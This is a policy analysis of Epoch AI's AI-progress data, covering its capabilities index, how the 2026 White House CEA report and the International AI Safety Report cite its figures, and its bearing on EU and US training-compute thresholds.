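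The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and they may publish only the flattering scores. Epoch AI partly corrects for selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but that doesn't help if a model was trained toward the test. Scores also shift slightly whenever new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 points in one Epoch AI dataset and 153.1 in a later one.

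### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Three Epoch AI analyses provide the best evidence that AI progress has accelerated, though their estimates of the rate differ. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that had the highest ECI when they were released, from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best when they meet at April 8, 2024. The top ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

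With only 17 points, a bend could appear by chance, so the staff resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line beat a single straight one in 80–90% of the resamples, depending on the statistical criterion. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3× to 3.1×, and the range for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. This is good evidence that progress got faster, but the data don't support a date nearly as precise as April 2024.

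The date also seems too early for the usual explanation, reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first of those in September 2024. The mismatch may arise because the method requires the lines before and after the bend to connect. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models and found growth of 14 and 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already almost five points above the other one. Extended backward, these two lines cross in early February 2024. A method that doesn't allow jumps would therefore show a sudden jump in September as a bend several months earlier.

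The 6-point rate may exaggerate the contrast, though. Its line starts with a big advance, GPT-4 in March 2023, and the record then rose by only 0.3 points until Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, which makes the earlier trend look slow. The analysis that started in 2021 found 8.3 points a year before the bend. The samples are again small, with ten record-setting models on one line and 13 on the other.

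Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) contains the most careful test of whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's staff fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast, but several other curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

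The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. Another possible reason is that the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks. Those three measures also overlap in what they test, so they aren't independent confirmations. An education or health ministry shouldn't assume that AI has improved equally fast at drafting policy or advising patients.

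### The latest values

According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI in September 2026, at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The 90% ranges for recent leading models extend about three points in each direction, so a two-point lead is too small to show which model is better. The order also depends on the subject, with Astra ahead on mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. In early November, Epoch AI still gave the growth rate as 14 points a year. If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, that horizon doubles about every four months.

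Astra is also a small test of the trend. Epoch AI fitted its line to data from September 1, before it had a score for Astra, and the last record-setting model in the fit was Claude Fable 5 from June. The line gives 165 to 166 for the first half of September, with a 90% range of about 162 to 171, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. The forecast had looked worse over the summer, because no new model beat Fable 5 while the line rose by more than three points. One correct forecast three months ahead is modest evidence. The trend can be tested again soon, as the line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a range of 166 to 176.

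## Which official documents use Epoch AI's figures, and how accurately?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House report published by the Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, probably makes the fullest official use of Epoch AI's data. It considers whether AI could pull some national economies ahead of the rest, as the Industrial Revolution did. Eight of its 14 figures list Epoch AI as a source. The numbers almost always match Epoch AI's, but the text sometimes goes beyond what the data can support. The most important example is the claim that the United States has about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI.

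### Eight figures in the White House report

The Council uses this data mainly to argue that the United States is ahead of China and the European Union in AI, and that the technology is changing so fast that future systems will probably be very different from today's.

| What the figure shows | What the Council argues from it | Age of the data in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of AI models since 2012 | Developers can improve models by adding resources | A few weeks |
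| Cost of training at cloud rental rates | Companies keep investing despite rising costs | Growth rates stop in 2024 |
| AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Use of AI is growing fast | Over a year |
| OpenAI's revenue next to other companies that grew quickly | Its growth so far is fast but has precedents | About three months |
| OpenAI's projected revenue next to that of larger companies | Its future growth could exceed all precedents | About three months |
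| Large-scale AI systems by country | The United States leads in performance | The text uses a total for 2024 |
| Countries' shares of GPU cluster performance | The United States leads in computing capacity | About eight months |
| Chips behind Chinese AI models | China relies on American hardware | About three months |

The Council's claims about training compute are largely accurate. It says the compute used to train models has risen more than a billionfold since 2012. Grok 4, the top model on its chart, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and a billionth of that is 5×10¹⁷, near the bottom of the chart. A billionfold rise over 13 years is about 4.9 times a year, which fits the 4–5 times that Epoch AI recommends. The Council's other figure, about fourfold a year since 2010, is right for notable models, though the analysis behind it stops in May 2024.

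The revenue data was more out of date when the Council published it. The Council writes in the present tense that revenues at top AI companies triple each year, but its chart stops in the second half of 2024. If revenues did keep tripling, they were about three times as high a year after the chart ends. The Council notes that many AI metrics double every few months, which is a good reason to date each one.

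The chart of OpenAI's projected revenue lists only Epoch AI as its source, but the projection is OpenAI's own. Epoch AI compared it with the past growth of companies such as Google and Amazon. The Council's text attributes the projection to OpenAI and mentions that some people doubt it, so only someone who copied the chart without the text would mistake the projection for an Epoch AI forecast.

Two smaller errors come from loose wording. The Council correctly reports that training costs have grown by 2.4 times a year, then describes this as "annually doubling costs". From 2016 to 2024, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies costs by about 1,100, while doubling multiplies them by 256. The Council also writes that prices fall by 9 to 900 times a year "depending on the model". Epoch AI's range depends on the task and the level of performance, and the savings come largely from switching to newer,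 cheaper models, so a department that stays with one model may see no price cut.

The notes under the charts include caveats that are missing from the main text. For example, according to the notes, the training costs cover only the final training run, and the Google DeepMind revenue figures are estimates from app use and web traffic. The main text says that Grok 4 "cost about $490 million to train", without mentioning that this covers only the final run. Officials who quote the report will mostly quote its sentences, so they can easily leave out a caveat that appears only under a chart.

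### Does the United States have 74% of the world's AI computing power?

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the United States had about 74% of the world's AI compute capacity in May 2025. The figure comes from Epoch AI's cluster database. A note under the council's chart says the database covers roughly 10–20% of global GPU cluster performance, so the calculation leaves out most of the total.

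A share of a partial sample equals the share of the total only if the missing part has the same mix of countries. Otherwise, the calculation is:

US share of the total = coverage × 74% + (1 − coverage) × US share of the missing part

At 15% coverage, the result depends almost entirely on the missing part:

| US share of the missing clusters | US share of the world total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 54% |
| 65% | 66% |
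| 74% | 74% |
| 85% | 83% |

A small sample can be accurate if it is chosen at random or corrected for the groups it missed, which is how pollsters can describe a whole country after questioning a thousand people. Epoch AI can't choose clusters at random. It finds them through training reports, news articles, press releases and web searches, so a cluster is more likely to be in the data if someone has written about it publicly. The 74% figure is too high if Chinese owners are more secretive than the big American cloud companies, and too low if they are less secretive.

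The 74% figure could still be close. Epoch AI acknowledges that reporting is uneven across companies, sectors and types of hardware, but believes the distribution in its data is "broadly representative". Its chip ownership data, which starts from sales rather than known clusters, gives some support. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held between 63% and 71% of the world's AI computing power from early 2024 to the end of 2025. The cluster database covers at most a fifth of the total, so even if those five companies owned every cluster in it, they would also own more than half of the computing power it misses. Some of their chips are in other countries, so their share of ownership isn't quite the same as the share located in the United States.

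China's 15% share in the cluster data also looks plausible. ChinaTalk's very rough estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China would be 19% of the 15 million that existed worldwide in early January 2026. The share located in China should be lower, because the estimate includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The two totals may also not be from exactly the same date.

All of this is good evidence that the United States has more than half of the world's AI computing power, but the evidence for 74% is much weaker. A range of about 55% to 85% would be easier to defend. The Council could have made its claim accurate by writing that the United States has about 74% of the computing power *in the clusters that Epoch AI has identified*.

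### Where the caveat went missing

The Council didn't lose this caveat on its own. Epoch AI had already dropped it from the page that the Council cites.

| Source | What the US share refers to |
|---|---|
| Summary by Epoch AI, reprinted by Human Progress | About 75% of computing power "in our dataset" |
| Data Insight by Epoch AI | About three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance" |
| Main text by the Council of Economic Advisers | About 74% of "the world's compute capacity for AI" |

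The same thing happened to another figure from this research. In the web version of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of global AI compute "in our dataset" rises from 40% to 80%. In the paper version, the same numbers describe companies' share of total AI compute, so anyone who quotes the paper word for word will overstate what Pilz and colleagues measured.

The Council did better than the Data Insight by putting the coverage figure under its chart. But the Council's text broadened the claim from GPU clusters to all AI compute capacity. These quantities differ because only some of the clusters in the database do AI work, and many AI chips are in installations that the database doesn't include.

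The share was also eight months old, and Epoch AI warns that country shares may change dramatically. For example, it lists a campus in Abu Dhabi whose second phase, planned for 2030, would have about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had in early January 2026. Epoch AI derived this very rough estimate from the site's planned power capacity, and the campus may never reach that size.

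Officials have no newer figure that directly replaces the 74%. Epoch AI now marks the cluster database as deprecated and refers readers to its data center records. Those cover more of the world's computing power, about 46%, but most of the sites are in the United States because Epoch AI's staff have searched hardest there. A country share calculated from them could easily be less accurate than the 74%.

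### A count that passed through Our World in Data

The Council of Economic Advisers compares countries by their number of AI models, using a figure that changed meaning as it passed through several publishers. Epoch AI keeps a list of large-scale models, meaning those that took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Our World in Data used the list to chart the cumulative number of these models in each country. The Council cites that chart for the statement that the United States has 154 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", about half of a world total of 331 in 2024.

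The share is close enough, since 154 out of 331 is 47%, but the description of the models is wrong. Epoch AI uses 10²³ FLOP as a minimum, and the note under the Council's chart correctly refers to systems "exceeding" it. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, so a model can qualify with a third of GPT-3's compute. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 170 times as much as GPT-3. The Council's sentence suggests that the 331 models are similar, but the largest took hundreds of times more compute than the smallest.

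The Council presents the count as evidence of performance, but a country with ten models just above the minimum would tie with a country that had ten frontier models. The word "size" is also misleading, because it usually refers to the number of parameters in a model, and the list is based on training compute.

The text and the note also omit the caveat that Epoch AI's list is more likely to miss Chinese models than others, so the American share of all such models may be lower than 47%. The source line names both Epoch AI and Our World in Data for a single dataset, which could falsely suggest that two independent sources agree.

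### Chinese models and American chips

The Council of Economic Advisers writes that almost all Chinese AI models are "trained on U.S. hardware". The chart supporting this claim comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and uses Epoch AI's data.

The claim can cover only models whose hardware is known, and many developers don't disclose theirs. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. It puts Epoch AI's coverage lower than its own, with training hardware reported for 38% of models.

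The models with unknown hardware may differ from the rest. Zhipu AI is the only notable developer that Hugging Face found had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek trains on them too, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this in its technical documents. Some evidence for other developers is available only in Chinese, so researchers who rely on English sources would miss it.

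The chart probably raises the American share a little further by counting as Chinese any model with at least one Chinese organization among its developers. That includes joint projects with American universities or companies, which are presumably more likely to use American chips. Even so, most Chinese models trained before 2026 likely used American hardware, but "almost all" is accurate only for the models whose developers have named their chips.

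The Council's errors don't all favor its conclusion. Describing cost growth as doubling makes AI investment look less dramatic, and old revenue data makes AI companies look smaller. But the two claims with the most important missing caveats, the 74% figure and the claim about Chinese hardware, both support the message that the United States dominates. Neither is essential to the overall ranking, since the Council also reports, without using Epoch AI's data, that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China.

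### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. It is the second edition of a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and it came out in February 2026, two weeks after the White House report. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat and the British government owns the copyright, but the writers control the content and make no specific policy recommendations.

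At least nine of the report's references are Epoch AI publications, and at least two more are papers by people who worked there. These 11 are a small share of the report's references, which total 1,451 according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British research institute BISI. But seven of the 11 support a single section, on what AI might be able to do by 2030.

| Claim in the report | What it takes from Epoch AI or its staff | How accurately |
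|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP | Chart from the models database | Accurate, with suitable hedging |
| Training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year | The same chart, which shows the trend | Accurate, but without a range |
| The compute needed for a given performance falls 2–6× a year | Paper on algorithmic progress | Accurate once, then misdescribed |
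| GPT-5 is more efficient than GPT-4.5 | Analysis of the two models' training compute | Hedged on the compute, but not on the conclusion |
| Revenue of major AI companies has grown since 2023 | Chart of annualized revenue | Described as an estimate |

The growth rate for training compute matters most because Bengio and colleagues base a projection on it. They write that if compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. The arithmetic is right for five years of growth, but at fourfold a year, the low end of the range Epoch AI recommended in 2024, the increase would be only about 1,000 times. Bengio and colleagues give only the higher figure, though they discuss what might slow growth.

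The White House report and the Safety Report, published only weeks apart, give different growth rates from the same source. Neither is mistaken, because the White House's fourfold rate describes notable models since 2010, while the Safety Report's fivefold rate describes the models that use the most compute. An official who read both could reasonably conclude that the experts disagree, or that growth had sped up between the two reports. A sentence in each report stating which models its rate covers would have prevented this confusion.

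Bengio and colleagues give the report's figure for algorithmic efficiency two different meanings in the same section. They first correctly describe a 2–6 times annual reduction in the compute needed for the same performance, slightly rounding up the underlying paper's range, which works out to about 1.8–5.3 times. A page later, they call it a "2–6x performance gain per year". Cutting the compute needed for a given test score to a third doesn't triple the score, so a reader who saw only the second version would greatly overestimate how fast AI improves. Later in the section, they describe estimates of algorithmic progress as highly uncertain.

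Bengio and colleagues use a cautious Epoch AI estimate to support a firmer claim about GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 used less compute. Bengio and colleagues keep the word "likely" when they cite this inference. But they use it to explain why GPT-5 "is more efficient", and they don't hedge that conclusion, even though the example depends on the inference being right.

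Epoch AI's data also supports one of the four scenarios for 2030 that the report reprints from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In this scenario, rapid progress continues and developers keep increasing compute and data without reaching serious limits before 2030. Bengio and colleagues cite Epoch AI's models database and one other source for how far growth could continue. The database can show that training compute has grown quickly so far, but the scenario needs other evidence that there will be enough electricity, chips and money for this to continue.

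The report also draws on Epoch AI's work less directly, through forecasts of how well AI will do on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI's staff built. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

### Who wrote and checked the report

Epoch AI's staff were also involved in producing the Safety Report. Anson Ho was in the writing group and co-wrote at least two of the works the report cites, the paper on algorithmic progress and the analysis of GPT-5. Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain reviewed the report informally, and Denain co-wrote two of the Epoch AI publications it cites. The writing group also included Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, whom Epoch AI lists as a board member. The first edition, published in January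 2025, had Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, among its authors.

Two other contributors to the report, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, are enthusiastic users of Epoch AI's work, and Epoch AI quotes both in its survey of satisfied readers. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people specialize in measuring AI progress, and the report lists its contributors' affiliations.

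Epoch AI staff helped write the report, which probably reduced the risk of misreading Epoch AI's data but also means the report isn't an independent check on it. Bengio and colleagues cited Epoch AI's estimates without recalculating them. The industry reviewers, who included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, may have provided a better check. Those companies know how much compute they used and could have objected to a badly wrong figure, although they also had reasons to keep the correct one private.

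### Other official documents

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. It names four of them, including two by official bodies, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Federal Reserve. The table adds other official documents with a known link to Epoch AI.

| Document | Date | Purpose | Known link to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government's vision on generative AI | 2024 | National policy | Cites Epoch AI, according to Time |
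| First International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Scientific evidence for governments | Two Epoch AI staff among the authors |
| IEA, *Energy and AI* | April 2025 | Outlook for energy and AI | On Epoch AI's list of notable mentions |
| Federal Reserve, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* | October 2025 | Comparison of countries | On Epoch AI's list of notable mentions |
| OECD, *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* | 2026 | Scenarios for planning | Models database cited for one scenario in the Safety Report's version |

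Some of these documents are more closely linked to Epoch AI's work than others. Epoch AI lists the mentions it considers important, but a listed document's conclusions may not depend on Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI also has an interest in choosing impressive names for the list.

Official documents also cite each other's figures. The Council of Economic Advisers cites the Federal Reserve note for private AI investment of over $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union between 2013 and 2024. It cites the IEA for an estimate that data centers could need over 10% of today's gallium supply by 2030. A figure from Epoch AI could pass from one official document to another in the same way, though neither of these figures is about training compute or chips.

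None of the four mentions that Epoch AI highlights comes from a non-Western government, but its figures reach such governments through the Safety Report. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all nominated members of the report's advisory panel, and India's technology minister wrote one of the forewords. Officials in those countries therefore had access to Epoch AI's figures, but this doesn't show that they adopted them. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

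### Has a figure changed a decision?

Citations are common, but they are weak evidence of influence, because an official may add a number to illustrate a point that colleagues had already settled. A citation is stronger evidence if the argument would fail without the figure, and stronger still if the figure changed a government's decision.

Some official arguments depend on Epoch AI's data. Without it, the Council of Economic Advisers would have no support for its claim about the American share of computing capacity and very little for its claim about the growth of training compute. Its wider conclusion that the United States leads in AI would still have support from evidence on investment and model performance. The Safety Report depends on the data more heavily in its section on 2030. Its 3,000-fold projection requires a growth rate, as does its warning that progress could slow if investors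 stop paying for ever larger training runs.

There is no clear public evidence that any of these documents changed a government's decision. The Council's report ends with a section on the administration's AI policies, which cites no Epoch AI data. The government had already adopted the main policies before the report came out. In July 2025, President Trump signed the tax law that the Council credits with encouraging data center construction. The AI Action Plan and an order to speed up data center permits came out the same month, and an order against state-level barriers followed in December. Epoch AI's figures helped the Council explain those policies, but the report was published in January 2026, too late to influence their adoption.

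The closest reported case is the KIRA Center's report on Germany's computing capacity. Fox, who co-wrote the report, told Epoch AI that it informed conversations with senior policymakers, but he didn't claim that they changed a budget or plan as a result.

Officials may also base decisions on advice that never appears in a document. In 2025, Epoch AI took part in the first meeting of the British government's AI Energy Council and did paid consulting for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. If officials changed their plans after these conversations, outsiders would be unlikely to find out. European law may provide clearer evidence, because an estimate of training compute can affect a developer's legal duties under it.

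## What part does Epoch AI play in laws that use compute thresholds?

Epoch AI has no formal role in these laws, but its estimates are useful to regulators. European and American rules place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, and most developers don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's director also co-wrote a study for the European Commission that recommends raising the main European threshold tenfold. There is much less evidence for the common claim that Epoch AI's data determined the thresholds.

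### What the thresholds do

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is only a rough guide to how risky a model might be, but that a developer can estimate compute before training starts. They therefore propose using a compute threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should help determine which safeguards the developer needs.

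| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test and secure the model | In force |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Over 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Not legally binding |
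| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California and New York laws | Over 10²⁶ operations | Safety and transparency duties | Adopted after the order's revocation |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact, such as by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

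A provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users. According to the European Commission, since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

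The 10²³ FLOP threshold is an "indicative criterion" for whether a model is general-purpose, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The Commission's draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Act's preamble suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3's dataset, and the draft threshold after 1.7 trillion. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

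The American order may never have applied to a finished model. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. But the order also covered training that was planned or under way, so it could have applied to xAI while the company was developing Grok 3.

### Did Epoch AI's data set the thresholds?

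Sevilla's group published its first large dataset in February 2022, before the American order of October 2023 and before EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the AI Act that December. American and EU officials could therefore have consulted the dataset to see how much compute existing models had used.

No known drafting record shows that lawmakers used Epoch AI's data to choose either threshold, and neither number has a published derivation. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, says that the law should set "an initial threshold" and adjust it over time, and that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about adjustments. It doesn't explain the choice of 10²⁵.

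The best evidence against the claim comes from a study that Sevilla co-wrote. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that lawmakers "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time. Sevilla would presumably have known if his organization's data had determined the number, and his co-authors would have had little reason to guess. The study also discusses a critic's objection that neither threshold has a clear scientific justification. It agrees that regulators should explain their reasoning, but offers no derivation of either number.

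The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP fits Epoch AI's data, but negotiators could have chosen it without that data. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 10²⁵ was a reasonable choice for a negotiator who wanted to include GPT-4 and leave out nearly everything older. That choice required only a rough idea of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports that anyone could read.

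The evidence that Epoch AI influenced the 10²³ criterion is slightly stronger. Epoch AI was already tracking models above 10²³ FLOP when the Commission replaced 10²² with 10²³, and outside experts, including Sevilla, had advised on the guidelines. However, Epoch AI describes 10²³ as a threshold "used in some AI regulatory frameworks", so it may have taken the number from regulators.

The documents that do cite Epoch AI's work all came later. In them, officials used its figures to explain and review the thresholds, but not to choose them.

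### The study for the European Commission

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. They worked closely with the AI Office and produced six studies, which the Centre released in October 2025. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote the one on compute thresholds.

The study recommends that developers estimate their training compute in two ways, by counting operations and from chip-hours, and report both. The figure used for legal purposes would be the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's data and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For example, a developer might report 9×10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.26×10²⁵ by the other. The geometric mean would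 be 1.06×10²⁵, which is just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers prefer the chip-hours method because it works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets.

Under the preamble to the Act, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts toward the threshold, while Epoch AI's main figures cover only the final training run. A model slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's database could therefore be above the legal threshold.

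Expert advice on which compute to count toward a threshold has changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later, Heim and his new co-authors recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters. By then, DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

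Their rule would also count the compute that a model uses to generate its own training data. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, so counting only the training step would have missed nearly all of the total. The ratio is probably much lower in reinforcement learning for language models.

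Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the threshold rise to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office has limited staff to evaluate them. Their recommendation fits the Act's emphasis on the most advanced models. The main objection is that a model doesn't become safer because a competitor trains a larger one. They answer that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

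The two recommendations didn't match at first. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP included only two with estimates above 10²⁶, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Eight others had no numerical estimate, so at most ten could have been above 10²⁶. The recommendation looks better for 2026, because Epoch AI expected the number of models above 10²⁶ to rise from about 10 to about 30 that year.

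The Act gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notification when the developer commits its chips to the training run, a second when training ends, and a third when the model is final. They estimate that developers commit the chips between a few days and four weeks before training starts. The first notification would include the number and type of chips, the expected utilization and the planned duration, so that officials could check the compute estimate.

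The study suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year, and elsewhere favors continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. It also considers automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok 4, that would now be about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would have stayed there for at least a year after Grok 4's release, because no larger run was publicly known. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could influence such a threshold by choosing what to disclose.

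### Compute as a weaker guide to capability

Erben and colleagues warn that the link between the compute used for a model's main training run and its capability has weakened. They point out that reasoning models use extra compute while answering, and that developers can improve an existing model with little extra compute by using well-chosen data. In one experiment they cite, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of the original compute.

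If developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them this way, capability could rise a long way with little increase in training compute. The study acknowledges that this would make compute thresholds ineffective. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because it would bring in many ordinary models and could still miss the most capable ones. The study found no sign of this happening, but the expert group finished its work in June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, so a threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

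The study still concludes that compute is a better basis for thresholds than the alternatives. A threshold based on test scores would measure capability more directly, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform. A threshold based on cost would need frequent adjustment as chips improve, and regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

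### Is this policy advice?

Epoch AI says it makes no official policy recommendations, though its staff may express personal opinions. The study recommends "adjusting the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP", and Epoch AI's director is one of its four authors.

According to the study's disclaimer, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's organization. In a separate note, the editors say the recommendations are not the Commission's position either. Formally, then, the advice comes from four individuals, and Epoch AI has kept to its policy.

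The distinction is less clear in practice, because Sevilla runs Epoch AI, the study uses its charts and data, and an official would naturally connect the recommendation with the organization. Sevilla may also disagree with parts of the study, and readers can't tell from the disclaimer which ones. Officials should treat the 10²⁶ recommendation as informed advice from people with a view on the question, and Epoch AI's counts as evidence they can assess separately.

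Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that a fixed threshold would require regulators either to expand their capacity or to raise the threshold over time, but it doesn't say which they should do. Epoch AI also does paid consulting for the AI Office, but that advice doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers the threshold.

### What regulators can do with public estimates

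Epoch AI counts the models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. By June 2025, it had identified over 30, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. Its detailed list has 33, and it does not appear to have published a later count. If developers kept releasing two a month, there would be about 70 by the end of 2026, but this is only a simple extrapolation.

Six of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates are close to the threshold, at between 1.0×10²⁵ and 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, including one from the French company Mistral. Any of them could be below the threshold if its estimate is slightly too high. Epoch AI also doesn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately, but the law may treat some of them as new models.

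To project how many models will exceed a compute threshold, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest future training run from expected spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be spread out below that run much as it has been since 2010, and multiplies the share of models above the threshold by the number of notable models expected each year. In its middle scenario, the largest run in 2030 uses a $200 billion cluster. The clusters in the low and high scenarios cost $30 billion and $1 trillion.

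*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, and Erben and colleagues have made projections for the current European threshold.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
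| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (about 60 to 500 across scenarios) |

The first range is too wide for planning staff numbers, and its lower end is below the 33 models that Epoch AI had already found. The other forecasts are more useful, but they agree mainly on the direction. Epoch AI's middle scenario assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold offsets only about a year and a half of growth, so the Commission would need to raise it more than once to keep covering a similar number of models.

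The European Commission's questions and answers cite Epoch AI for the estimate that a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros" to train, a figure the Commission was already using in December 2024. It is about right for many of the models on Epoch AI's list but probably too high for one that only just reaches the threshold. At 40% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Erben and colleagues give an even lower figure of about $7 million.

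The cost also falls as chips improve. Erben and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, which would cut the cost by about a quarter. An official who relied on the older figure could underestimate how many smaller companies can afford to cross the threshold.

The AI Office could find providers that haven't notified it by comparing the notifications it receives with Epoch AI's list and asking about any listed model that hasn't been notified. Erben and colleagues suggest two similar checks: estimating compute from test scores and keeping a map of large computing clusters. Epoch AI already does versions of both. A map would be useful because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, where the AI Office would have trouble getting information from cloud companies.

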